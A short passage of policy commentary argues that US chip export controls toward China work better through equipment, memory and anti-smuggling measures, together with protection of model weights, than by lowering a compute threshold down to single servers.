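If compute may matter less in a few years, the best combination is probably controls on equipment and memory, enforcement against smuggling and large-scale rental, and better protection against distillation and the theft of model weights. The United States would do better to let the 12 million limit become less effective than to keep lowering it until it covers single servers and gaming cards, because by then a Chinese company with a few hundred chips of its own could train the same models without renting any.
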